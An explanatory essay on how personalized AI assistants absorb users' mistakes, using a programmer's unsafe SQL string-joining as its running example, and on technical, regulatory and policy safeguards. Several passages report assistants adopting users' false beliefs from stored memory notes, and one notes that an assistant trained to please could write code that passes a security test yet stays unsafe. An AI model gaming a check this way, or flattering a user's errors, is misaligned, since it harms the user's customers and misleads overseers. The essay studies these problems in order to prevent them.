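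When a fact was missing from the history, the search system correctly reported this 99.0% of the time, while the adapters did so 8.7% of the time and otherwise gave an invented answer. However, only the search system had an instruction to report when it found nothing relevant. With a similar instruction, the adapters reached 53.3%. The adapters were better than the search system at recalling facts that were in the history.

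Deng then switched off part of each adapter. The models became 33 percentage points better at recognizing missing facts but 20 points worse at recalling facts in the history. The same weights contributed to the mistakes and to the recall, so switching them off reduced both. Our programmer's adapter might have the same problem if the weights that produce her joined strings also help with her naming or layout.

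On a different test using real product reviews, Deng tried eight ways of training the adapters. One added a KL penalty, and another mixed in general instructions and answers. All eight scored between 60.5% and 66.0% on a measure of how much the adapters had captured about the user, compared with 60.0% for the original method. He attributes this ceiling to the test, so it's not strong evidence that the two protections fail. But neither the KL penalty nor the general data provided any information about which claims were wrong.

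### Adding expert examples

Expert examples can provide that information. Suppose half of the assistant's training queries are our programmer's edited versions, 95% of which contain joined strings, and the other half are prepared statements written by a security expert. If the assistant learns by imitation, it will join strings about 47.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0). The expert's examples would have to make up about 90% of the data to bring this below 10%.

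That much expert data would drown out her harmless preferences. If the expert writes keywords in lowercase, the assistant will rarely use capitals. The developer can avoid this by having the expert correct the programmer's own queries and change nothing except the unsafe part:

| | Her version | A typical expert example | Her version with an expert's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Capitals | Lowercase | Capitals |
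| Customer's name | Joined into the string | Passed separately | Passed separately |

Training on the last column teaches the assistant both her style and the safe method. Experts don't have time to make these corrections for every user, but a language model could make many of them if the developer tested the results.

Using her own files also helps because a model tends to continue a file as its apparent author would. If all the safe examples come from polished expert projects and all the unsafe ones from her files, the model could learn to use prepared statements in polished projects and joined strings in hers. It might then pass a general security test and still write unsafe queries for her.

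The developer also has to keep the expert examples in the training data. If the assistant sees them only in the first week, months of our programmer's edits can overwrite what it learned. The forgetting experiments suggest replaying some of the expert examples in every update. But in those experiments, the new task was mostly unrelated to the older material. Her edits contradict the expert's examples, so they may require more replay.

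### Adding a reward from a test

A test can separate a mistake from a style without any expert examples. Suppose the developer runs the attack string on every query during training and adds a cost of λ to those that let the attacker in. Training then minimizes the average of

```
c(x,y) + λ · fail(x,y) + β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]
```

where c(x,y) is the edit cost, as before, and fail(x,y) is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. In our example, a prepared statement costs 1 because the programmer rewrites it, and a joined string costs λ because it fails the test. The KL penalty is weak here, with β at 0.25, and the reference model starts at 10% for both joined strings and capitals:

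| Cost of failing the test (λ) | Joined strings | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 86% |
| 1 | 10% | 86% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 86% |

A stronger KL penalty would lower both columns. The test lowers only the share of joined strings, because a query in capitals passes as easily as one in lowercase. The penalty for failing the test must also be larger than the penalty for her edit. If the two are equal, they cancel out and the assistant returns to the reference model's share of 10%.

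Cao and colleagues multiply the user's satisfaction score by the result of an outside check. A separate model gives an answer a 1 if it covers everything the user asked for and a 0 if it doesn't, so an incomplete answer scores zero however much the user likes it. When a user gives no score, the assistant predicts one. In pairs where the user and the predicted scores each favored one answer, they favored the same one 73% of the time.

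The check covers only completeness, so a joined string would pass. A developer could instead use an attack test that scores 0 for a failure and 1 for a pass, and multiply that score by the programmer's rating, so that a high rating can't make up for a failed test. If she would give a joined string 9 out of 10 and a prepared statement 2, the products are 0 and 2, and the assistant learns to prefer the safe query. But if she rates the prepared statement 0, both products are 0, and the reward doesn't favor either query.

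Both methods depend on how well the test detects mistakes. A test that uses an attack string with a single quotation mark may miss other ways of breaking into the database, and an assistant trained to please the user could learn to write a query that passes the test but is still unsafe. For emails or medical notes, the developer may have to use a model to grade each draft against written guidelines, and that model can make mistakes too.

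### Giving each user only eight numbers

Developers can also limit how much of the model each user's data can change. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found that adapters trained separately for different users had a lot in common. A set of 32 directions of change, learned from one group of users, accounted for 54–68% of the changes in other users' adapters. Random directions accounted for less than 1%.

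Their system, LINEUP, therefore shares most of its adaptation among users:

1. Before it meets a new user, it learns a bank of 32 small adapters, called *factors*, from other people's data.
2. The new user's history selects a set of candidate factors.
3. Each request then activates four of them, with weights that depend on both the history and the request.
4. A code of eight numbers makes a further correction. These are the only numbers that the system trains on this user's data.

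If F_k is a factor and w_k its weight, the change to a table of weights in the model is

```
D = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + w₄F₄
```

The eight-number code takes up 16 bytes. Each private adapter that Sui and colleagues used for comparison had 4.19 million numbers. For 1,024 users, LINEUP would need about 151 megabytes of storage in total, and the private adapters about 8.6 gigabytes.

LINEUP also scored best on all 12 measures across six tasks from the LaMP benchmark. It predicted 64.5% of film tags correctly, for example, compared with 61.9% for private adapters and 63.2% for the best competing method. But LaMP measures how closely outputs match the user's own, so these results don't show whether LINEUP copies fewer mistakes.

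Eight numbers leave little room for an error that only one person makes, but one of the shared factors may already contain a common error. If many past users joined strings, our programmer's history could select the factor that does this. The history has more influence than one would expect from an eight-number code. Without the code, LINEUP still got 63.4% of the film tags right, but this fell to 49.7% with randomly chosen candidate factors.

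Sharing makes the system easier to inspect. Sui and colleagues suggest developers could audit the shared parts separately from the individual codes. They could test each factor on database requests and remove any that lead to queries built by joining strings, which would help every user at once. But there are 35,960 ways to choose four factors out of 32, and a combination might produce an error that none of its factors produces alone.

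### Answering first and personalizing second

Okite and colleagues suggest a remedy called Pref-Aligner, in which one agent answers the question without seeing any preferences. A second agent then gets the answer and the preferences, and makes light edits if necessary. It might cut a long explanation down to the result for someone who likes short answers. The idea is that editing a correct answer is less likely to introduce errors than writing a new one with the preferences in mind.

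On the PERG questions, this cut the share of right answers that became wrong from 5.6% to about 1% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It worked about as well when some of the preferences were irrelevant. The share of answers that were wrong or ignored a relevant preference fell from 12.6% to 6.8% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 20.9% to 18.1% for Llama 3 8B.

The system has to generate text twice, which is slower and more expensive. The first agent may also need information found only in the user's history. For example, if the programmer's database doesn't support prepared statements, an agent without that information will write a query that doesn't run.

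Pref-Aligner protects the answer from side effects of a harmless preference, such as a skipped step of reasoning in a short answer. It gives little protection when the preference itself is the mistake. For our programmer, the first agent would write a prepared statement, but the second would read "prefers joined strings" and could turn the statement into a joined string with a light edit. To prevent this, the developer could limit the second agent to changes in presentation, or run the attack test again after the second agent's edit. The tests on PERG didn't include this case.

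### Removing the user's influence when facts are at risk

Sun and colleagues let the user's history affect an answer unless it seems likely to distort a fact. Their method, FPPS, works on the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that a layer of the model passes on to the next layer. They first find the layer where a user's history most affects the probability of correct answers. The difference in that layer's hidden state with and without the history is the *personal shift*:

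```
v = h(x,u) − h(x)
```

Here x is the question and u is the history. A small classifier, called a probe, looks at h(x,u) and estimates the probability p that the history is interfering with facts. The mixed version of FPPS then changes the hidden state as follows:

```
if p ≥ τ:   h(x,u) − v
if p < τ:   h(x,u) + γ(p − 0.5) · s
```

If p reaches the threshold τ, FPPS subtracts the whole personal shift, which leaves the hidden state the model would have had without the history. Below the threshold, it makes a smaller adjustment along s, the average difference between the model's hidden states for factual and personal answers. The constant γ sets the size of this adjustment. When p is below 0.5, the adjustment makes the answer more personal.

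Sun and colleagues also tested a hard version, which either removes the shift or leaves it alone, and a soft version, which only makes the smaller adjustments. These are the results on PFQABench for Llama 3.1 8B, with relevant past chats in its prompt:

| Version | Personal questions right | Factual questions right |
|---|---|---|
| No FPPS | 35.6% | 8.8% |
| Soft | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Hard | 25.6% | 80.8% |
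| Mixed | 34.8% | 80.4% |

The hard version recovers the most facts but loses over a quarter of the correct personal answers, while the mixed version recovers nearly as many facts and loses very few of those answers. Replacing the probe with random guesses lowered the average of the two scores from 57.6% to 31.0%. In a simulation of a student learning from a personalized teacher, adding the mixed version to the teacher raised the student's accuracy by 7.0% on average.

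FPPS needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a model through a company's website can't add it. It also needs labelled examples to train the probe and settings tuned to each model. The best threshold for the mixed version ranged from 0.07 to 0.69 across models and ways of adding the history, although the researchers found that middle values usually worked well.

The probe was trained to separate factual questions whose answers the user's history distorts from personal questions that need that history. Our programmer's request for a query is both, because the answer should follow her naming and also be safe. FPPS removes both her capitals and her joined strings if the probe detects a risk, and keeps both if it doesn't. The histories in PFQABench were distracting but not wrong, so the probe has never had to detect a false belief, and it may not flag a history full of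 working queries as a risk.

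## Which checks can catch an inherited mistake before or after it is learned?

Penalties, expert examples and test rewards all act while the assistant trains. Developers can also check for inherited mistakes outside training by examining a lesson before saving it, testing an update before releasing it, and comparing the assistant's answers afterwards. These checks matter most for assistants that only keep notes, because those have no training to adjust.

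### Checking a correction before saving it

When our programmer writes "just use a plain string here", the assistant could run the attack test on her version before saving the lesson. If it fails, the assistant can discard the lesson or save it with a limit, such as "only in scripts with no outside input". For a medical note, the assistant could look up a guideline instead.

This check would catch only mistakes that a test or a written rule covers, including ones the user hasn't noticed. It would also sometimes delay a user who is right, such as the database specialist. Nobody seems to have tested such a check on users with known errors. Kongsilp's frozen reader also controls what an agent may learn, but it checks only whether the user approves.

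Memory systems can also discard a warning that the assistant has already given. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or only the notes a commercial memory system had saved, and counted how often it switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one. On moral dilemmas with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation and 18–41% with the notes. On science questions, it switched 1.1% of the time with the whole conversation and 3–4% with the notes.

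The main reason seems to be that the notes keep what the user said but drop the assistant's reply. With the memory system Mem0, the model followed the user's error on moral questions about as often when the assistant had disagreed (42.1%) as when it had been supportive (43.7%). If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. Replacing the notes with a summary of what both sides said lowered Mem0's usual rate from 41.0% to 12.8% without worsening its recall of facts. But the summaries could not be updated, so they might start to contradict one another over months of use.

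A model can't easily pick out harmful notes by reading them. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict which notes would turn a right answer wrong, and most scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This is a good reason to check lessons against something outside the conversation. Discarding every disputed correction would be a mistake, because users are sometimes right. When the simulated user was correct, the notes fixed at least 72% of the model's wrong moral answers and at least 37% of its wrong science answers.

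### Asking before acting

An assistant can ask the user what an unclear correction means. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an agent that looks for a relevant note before each task. If the request is ambiguous and the agent finds no note, it asks the user a question and saves the answer. The user can correct the agent after it acts, and a language model decides whether the correction is worth saving.

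The researchers tested this with 40 simulated people at home or at work and 20 simulated shoppers. The agent first learned their preferences, and then the preferences changed and it had to learn again. These are the shares of new tasks it got right after each stage, without any further help:

| Method | Home and office, first preferences | Home and office, changed preferences | Shopping, first preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
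|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Asking users questions helped at first. But after the home and office users changed their minds, an agent that relied on questions did worse than one with no memory. It already had a note of the old preference, so it detected no ambiguity and stopped asking.

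Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose there are T requests, a share γ of them are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change K times. If the agent asks k questions about each ambiguous request, each with m equally likely answers, and learns from its first mistake after every change, the expected number of mistakes is at most a constant times

```
K + γ · T / m^k
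```

Each question with m possible answers leaves 1/m of the possibilities, so the chance of still being wrong shrinks quickly with each question. With 1,000 requests, 20% of them ambiguous, three changes of preference and two questions with four possible answers each, the formula gives 3 + 200/16, or 15.5.

But a "mistake" here is any action other than the one the user prefers. If our programmer prefers joined strings, the formula counts every prepared statement as a mistake. Asking her which kind of query she wants would catch a wrong guess about her preference, but not a false belief that she would repeat in her answer.

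Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied when people want an assistant to ask. They showed people 500 conversations in which a user's preference was established, had become uncertain, or had been revised. When the preference was established, people wanted the assistant to act on it 90.4% of the time. When it was uncertain, this fell to 8.5%, and most wanted the assistant to confirm the preference, ask for more information or offer several options.

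Eight models still mostly acted on the old preference. When that preference was uncertain, they responded suitably only 37% of the time, although they could pick a suitable response from a list 82% of the time. Prompting didn't reliably help. In four smaller models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of suitable responses from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward that tied a model's internal choice of strategy to what people prefer raised the share to 65.5%.

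However, this training would not make an assistant question joined strings. Our programmer has stated her preference and never contradicted it, so it counts as established, and acting on it is the only response scored as correct on the benchmark. To catch her mistake, the assistant would need to ask whether her method is sound, not whether she still likes it.

Developers could instead make the assistant ask when a mistake would be costly. If p is the chance that a habit is a mistake, H is the harm it would do and c is the cost of asking, a question is worthwhile when

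```
p · H > c
```

If a question takes the programmer ten seconds and repairing an unsafe query takes her an hour, the assistant should ask whenever the chance that the query is unsafe exceeds about 0.3%, even before counting any harm to her customers. If a wrong guess about capitals takes her five seconds to fix, asking is never worthwhile. The assistant should also state the consequence in its question ("This version lets an attacker read every balance. Do you still want it?"). This rule is a proposal, and it depends on an estimate of the chance of a mistake, which may be wrong.

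Too many questions would annoy people, and current agents aren't good at choosing which ones to ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 130 tasks on a simulated phone, along with a record of the user's past activity. Some of the details missing from the tasks were in the record, but only the user knew the others. The best agent asked for just 44% of the details that only the user knew, yet 23–40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary or repeated. Making the agents go through a round of questions before starting raised their success rate but also led to more needless questions.

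### Testing an update before release

If an assistant learns by changing its weights, developers can test each new version before the user gets it. In software, a *regression test* checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. For a personal assistant, developers would test each update on a fixed set of requests with known requirements and reject it if it did too badly. Cursor tests new versions of Composer before releasing them, but each version goes to all its users rather than to one person.

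The test requests and their answers must never come from the user's own data, or the test could count her mistakes as correct. But the assistant should have her notes and adapter loaded during the test, just as PERG tests accuracy with the user's preference present.

Each important topic also needs its own limit. If ten out of 1,000 test requests are about databases, an assistant that gets all ten wrong loses only one percentage point overall. Each topic needs enough test requests to distinguish a real change from chance. If an update raises the share of unsafe queries from 5% to 15%, a test with 20 queries would find about three unsafe ones instead of one, which could easily be chance. A test with 200 queries would find about 30 instead of ten, which is much less likely to be chance.

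The rule should compare each update with the original model as well as with the previous version. Suppose the original gets 190 of 200 queries right, and the rule lets each update get two fewer right than the version before it. After ten updates, the score could fall to 170. A second rule that allows a total loss of four from the original score would stop this decline at the third update.

Such a test would catch any mistake it covers, including one the user shares, but it would miss errors on topics nobody thought to test. Rejecting an update would also discard the harmless preferences learned along with the mistake, unless the developer retrains the assistant without the data that taught the mistake. Nobody seems to have tried this rule on an assistant whose user has a known bad habit.

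### How medical regulators handle software that learns

Medical device makers have a formal version of this check. In the US, a company normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The company can choose to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes so that the FDA can authorize them together with the device. It can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

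FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts. Here are some of the details in the 2024 text, with a possible equivalent for our programmer's assistant:

| What the company specifies in advance | Possible equivalent |
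|---|---|
| Which changes it will make, how often, and whether software makes them automatically | The assistant adapts its naming and layout every night |
| Whether changes apply everywhere or locally, and what justifies a local change | The changes apply only to her, because her projects have their own style |
| How it will collect new data and keep test data separate | The assistant learns from her edits and takes a test based on other people's projects |
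| How it will test a change, and what score the change must reach | At least 99% of the test queries must resist the attack |
| How it will inform users and watch for problems | The assistant lists what changed, and the developer keeps testing its queries |
| The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Copying her layout could also bring in unsafe code |

The company has to compare the changed device with both the original and the most recent version. If a change fails the test and the company can't resolve the failure, it must record this and leave the change out. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces FDA's definition of test data, which says that these data are never used to train the software and should generally come from different sites than the training data. A hospital's own habits would then be less likely to shape the test.

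A plan can cover software that adapts differently in different places. The 2024 text gives "a specific clinical site or individual patients" as examples of what a local change might depend on. Those examples don't include individual clinicians, so it is unclear whether a plan could let software adapt to one doctor. But every change has to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, so matching a doctor's habits would probably not be enough to justify a change.

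FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 text, illustrates this with a made-up imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan allows the company to retrain the system to work faster if its accuracy stays above a set level. The company can release a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without a new application. The plan doesn't cover changing the dose of the drug used with the system, so that change needs a new application.

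This approach would fit a personal assistant that adapts in a few well-defined ways. It fits a general assistant less well, because the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes and nobody can list in advance everything a user might teach a chatbot. The test also can't catch a mistake the software has learned if the doctors who supply the correct answers make the same mistake.

### Showing the user both answers

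After release, an assistant can answer the same request twice, with and without the user's data. Researchers already use this comparison to measure errors caused by personalization. For example, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that adding a mistaken user memory made one model give the user's wrong answer 52.3% of the time, up from 24.3%.

A product could show the user its suggestions with and without their history. Our programmer would see a joined string marked "based on your past work" next to a prepared statement marked "without your history". This might catch a mistake she has never thought about, because she would again see the safe method her assistant had stopped offering.

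Comparing the personalized assistant's queries with the original model's would miss mistakes that both make. If the personalized assistant builds queries by joining strings 95% of the time and the original model does so 10% of the time, about 86% of the pairs will show the user an unsafe personalized query next to a safe one (0.95 × 0.9). In another 9.5%, both queries will be unsafe, and the user will get no warning.

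She may also pick the version that looks familiar. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, people didn't do better with the plan they preferred. The assistant should show her both the code and what each query does when someone attacks it. Every comparison takes extra computing and some of her attention, so the assistant could run most of them in the background and show her only the differences that affect a test result. These are proposals, and a trial would have to measure whether people change their minds or just learn to ignore the second answer.

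### Viewing and editing memories

Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT let users correct some of what they remember. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* explains that people in the US with a paid Google AI plan can open a list of the main things Gemini has learned about them and rewrite or delete any line. Gemini keeps a history of these edits. Turning memory off stops Gemini from saving new facts but doesn't delete the old ones.

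Users can delete a topic from Claude's memory or describe how Claude should change it, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. They can also pause memory, permanently erase all of it, or use an incognito chat that Claude won't remember.

These controls are useful when an assistant has misunderstood someone, saved something private or kept an outdated preference. They take little effort unless the user wants to review the whole list regularly. But they do little to catch the habit of building SQL queries by joining strings, because our programmer would agree with the note unless she already knew about SQL injection.

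The controls are much more useful once she knows about the mistake, because she can correct the note herself. But editing the note doesn't change her old files or any adapter.

Developers could attach evidence to each habit on the list, such as "joins strings in SQL queries; 14 of the last 15 failed the attack test". This idea is also untested, and it would work only for habits that the software can check. The assistant may have no test result to show her for a habit in how she writes emails or plans her work.

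## Whose standard should the assistant follow when the user and experts disagree?

If our programmer watches an attack succeed on her own site, she'll probably rewrite the query. But suppose she still wants the query built by joining strings. The assistant now knows what she wants and what security experts recommend, and it can't follow both.

It could do what she asks, because she knows her situation and has to live with the result. It could hold to the professional standard, because her work affects other people. Or it could tell her once that it disagrees and then do as she asks. Each answer is convincing in some cases and weak in others, so we'll compare them on three:

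- A writer in Mumbai asks her colleagues to "prepone" a meeting, which is Indian English for moving it earlier. Her assistant's usual English is American.
- A doctor chooses a treatment that the guideline doesn't recommend, for reasons that other specialists would find sensible.
- Our programmer joins strings on a site that shows customers their balances.

| | The writer | The doctor | The programmer |
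|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the result? | Mostly the writer | The patient | Mostly her customers |
| What might the user know that the assistant doesn't? | Her readers, and how she wants to sound | The patient's history and wishes | Little that would make this query safe |
| How soon can anyone check the outcome? | There may be nothing to check | Often after years, in many patients | In seconds |

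### The case for the user

Users often know things about their work that an assistant can't find out. A doctor has examined the patient, for example, and a writer knows that everyone on her team says "prepone". User corrections also let models fix errors that they can't fix alone.

People are also entitled to make their own choices, including poor ones. If an assistant keeps replacing a writer's words with ones it rates higher, she loses control of her own letters, even if some readers prefer the new version. An assistant that did this for millions of users would impose one taste on all of them, which no human editor could do.

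This argument is strongest when the person who decides also bears the result, as the writer does. A patient also takes the risk, even though the doctor knows more. Our programmer might lose her job after an attack, but her customers would lose their privacy and perhaps their money, and none of them agreed to that. Her right to run her own life doesn't include a right to take this risk for them.

### The case for professional standards

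Patients and bank customers usually can't judge the work they depend on. Professional standards let them trust it anyway, and people who enter a profession accept some limits on their freedom in return for that trust. On this view, a doctor's AI assistant shouldn't adopt her bad habits, just as a pharmacist shouldn't fill a dangerous prescription simply because she always writes it that way.

But the duty falls on the doctor, who can explain a decision to the patient and lose her license over a bad one. Software can do neither, which is a reason to let it question her but not overrule her. When Claude makes recommendations that affect someone's health or finances, Anthropic's usage policy requires that a qualified person be able to review them and that the person affected know AI was involved, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*. But if the reviewer is the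 doctor whose habit the assistant has copied, she'll probably approve a recommendation that repeats it.

The argument for following experts is weak in the writer's case, because no profession has the authority to decide that "prepone" is wrong. An assistant that treats American usage as the expert standard mistakes a common habit for a rule.

### What a common standard does to writing

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) measured what happens when people write with a model whose defaults come from another culture. They recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 participants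 to get suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

With the AI's suggestions, Indian participants finished a text in 35% less time and Americans in 30% less, though the gap between the groups could be due to chance. The Indian participants accepted more suggestions to get that speedup, and about 53% of their text came from the AI, compared with 42% for the Americans.

The two groups also wrote more alike when they used AI. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, where 1 would mean identical texts. To measure how far each group's style shifted, the researchers compared essays written with AI in one country with unaided essays from the other. Both shifts were small, but Indian writers moved toward the Americans' natural style nearly twice as far as the Americans moved toward the Indians'.

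A simple classifier also became less accurate at identifying which country an essay came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% overall, and from 82.9% to 60% on the leave emails, which don't mention festivals or food that could reveal the writer's country. The size of the email drop is uncertain because it is based on only 118 emails. Corrected grammar probably doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

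The topics people chose changed less clearly. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but similar shares of Indian participants chose Christmas with AI (5 of 36) and without it (3 of 24). The details they included differed more. One person without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, with AI, wrote of gifts, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

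GPT-4o was writing as it does by default here, not enforcing an expert standard or adapting to anyone. The study is relevant to the protections we discussed earlier because a KL penalty pulls every user's assistant toward such defaults. If the reference model rarely writes either joined strings or "prepone", the penalty that protects the programmer's customers also suppresses the writer's dialect.

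An outside measure of quality can have this problem too. Without AI, the Indian participants used a slightly less varied vocabulary than the Americans, and with AI the gap disappeared. A developer who scored writing by how varied its vocabulary was would have counted this as an improvement.

When AI suggestions make a text feel less like the writer's own, adapting them to her style restores some of that feeling. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (*Who Owns the Text?*, 2026) had 176 people write an email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI style coach. Half of them first supplied a sample of their writing, from which GPT-4o extracted five features, such as tone and sentence structure. After each task, participants rated how much the text felt like their own.

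| | Effect on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ownership, proposal with AI compared with the unaided email | −1.03 |
| Ownership, cover letter with AI compared with the unaided email | −0.85 |
| Ownership, with personalized suggestions compared with general ones | +0.43 |
| Quality, with personalized suggestions compared with general ones | −0.01 |

The first two rows compare different kinds of writing, so part of the drop may come from the tasks. People may feel less attached to a cover letter for an imaginary job. The effect of personalization is more reliable because the researchers assigned it at random. Without personalization, the suggestions contained stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset".

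Personalization also raised the AI's share of the final text by about five percentage points, with no gain in quality. People seem to accept more when a suggestion sounds like them, which is fine for a cover letter. If the same happens with code, our programmer might check a database query built by joining strings less carefully when it is in their usual layout than when it is in a stranger's. That is conjecture, but the study's method suggests the risk could be limited by building the profile from tone and sentence structure, which would leave out a false belief about databases.

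### When the guideline is wrong

In 1973, John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn reported that surgeons in some parts of Vermont removed tonsils more than ten times as often as surgeons in others. Illness could hardly have varied that much between neighboring areas. Wennberg later used the term *unwarranted variation* for differences in practice that patients' illnesses, patients' wishes and the medical evidence don't explain. An assistant that removed the warranted differences would make care worse.

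A doctor is justified in giving less than the standard dose when a patient is frail, but probably not when she does it because her teacher did. An assistant needs to know her reason, or at least see the patient's record, to tell these cases apart.

The guideline may also be wrong. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergies to keep peanuts away from them until age three. The Academy withdrew this advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. In 2015, a trial of 640 high-risk infants found that 17.2% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic to them at age five, compared with 3.2% of those who ate them regularly. US guidelines have recommended early peanuts for such infants since 2017. An assistant that always followed the guideline would have kept correcting a doctor who rightly recommended early peanuts in 2001.

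Such reversals aren't rare. Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in a leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 contradicted the practice and 138 supported it. The share of practices contradicted is probably lower for medicine as a whole, since researchers have more reason to test practices they already doubt.

This is a good argument against an assistant that enforces guidelines without exception, but a weaker argument for one that copies its doctor. Doctors learned from a trial comparing hundreds of children that the peanut advice was wrong. Nobody would have learned anything from one doctor's habit that her software silently repeated. If the assistant instead recorded each departure from the guidelines and the reason for it, a hospital could later compare the results.

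### Disagreeing once, then doing as the user asks

The compromise is appealing because the user gets information she may have lacked and still makes the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted something like it in the documents that set out how their models should behave.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, gives an example about code. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. It should also point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. Anthropic bases this on the user's right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". It also wants Claude to consider the interests of people who aren't giving it instructions, and to refuse actions that could cause severe harm. Claude has to judge how these principles apply in a given case.

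OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models have to understand what people intend and value, because instructions don't cover every situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage closest to this question. The model should consider how users might respond to information they lack or consequences they have overlooked, and it can raise these with them. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their actual decision. For example, it should give someone about to send an angry email a chance to reconsider, then let them choose.

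This rules out quietly swapping in a prepared statement because the programmer would want one on reflection. It also seems to rule out writing the joined string without mentioning the danger. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model what to do in hard cases. An angry email is an easy case because it mostly affects the sender. The programmer's query is harder because the people it puts at risk aren't in the conversation.

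### Do the rules cover habits?

According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style instructions because style should follow each user's preferences, and it counts the user's comments and context as evidence of those preferences. This helps the writer, whose corrections should teach the assistant to use "prepone". But OpenAI now also has rules that limit how the model uses memory. For instance, the model may draw on a user's known priorities when comparing job offers, but it has to make those assumptions visible so that the user can correct them.

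Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives more examples. In one, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate dessert, the model should check once, then place the order if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask at all. In another, a user who has said they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan view. OpenAI's principle is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have gotten a better answer without personalization.

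Read strictly, that principle forbids inherited mistakes. If the model would have written a prepared statement without our programmer's history, it shouldn't write a joined string because of that history. But her edits are also evidence of a preference, which the model is supposed to respect. The model can follow both rules only if it can tell that joining strings is more than a matter of style, and these examples don't show how. Anthropic's discussion of helpfulness is mostly about single requests and doesn't cover methods Claude picks up from a user. Anthropic does allow users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, but our programmer probably wouldn't endorse this habit.

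These are also descriptions of how the models should behave. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way.

It isn't clear what asking "once" means for an assistant that works with someone for a year. The doctor may explain that she gave an unusual drug because this patient couldn't tolerate the usual one. If the assistant saves "prefers the unusual drug" and never asks again, it may suggest that drug for patients who can tolerate the usual one. It should ask once for each kind of patient and save the reason with the preference. It also has to remember its own objection, which memory systems tend to drop while keeping what the user said.

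If the programmer has heard the warning and still asks for a joined string, the assistant could write that one query without adopting the habit. It would keep suggesting prepared statements by default, so that each unsafe query remains her decision. This would irritate her, and she could still type the line herself, but the assistant wouldn't spread the mistake to pages where she never asked for it. The writer doesn't need this protection, so her assistant can make "prepone" its default after a correction or two.

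### Who sets the limits

Our programmer's employer also has a say, since it owns the site and has a duty to protect its customers. In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argued that personalization could make models more useful and give people more control over them, but could also invade privacy, encourage dependence and divide society. They proposed a preliminary way to divide authority among three levels. Governments would set limits that nobody can change, the organizations that provide an assistant would add their own requirements, and users could adapt it freely within both.

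The companies' published rules now rank authority in a similar way, with the model's developer at the top. OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the work within those applications, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic likewise lets a business restrict what its users can change. The programmer's firm could therefore require prepared statements on every public page and leave the use of capital letters to her. A hospital could require a reason for each departure from a guideline.

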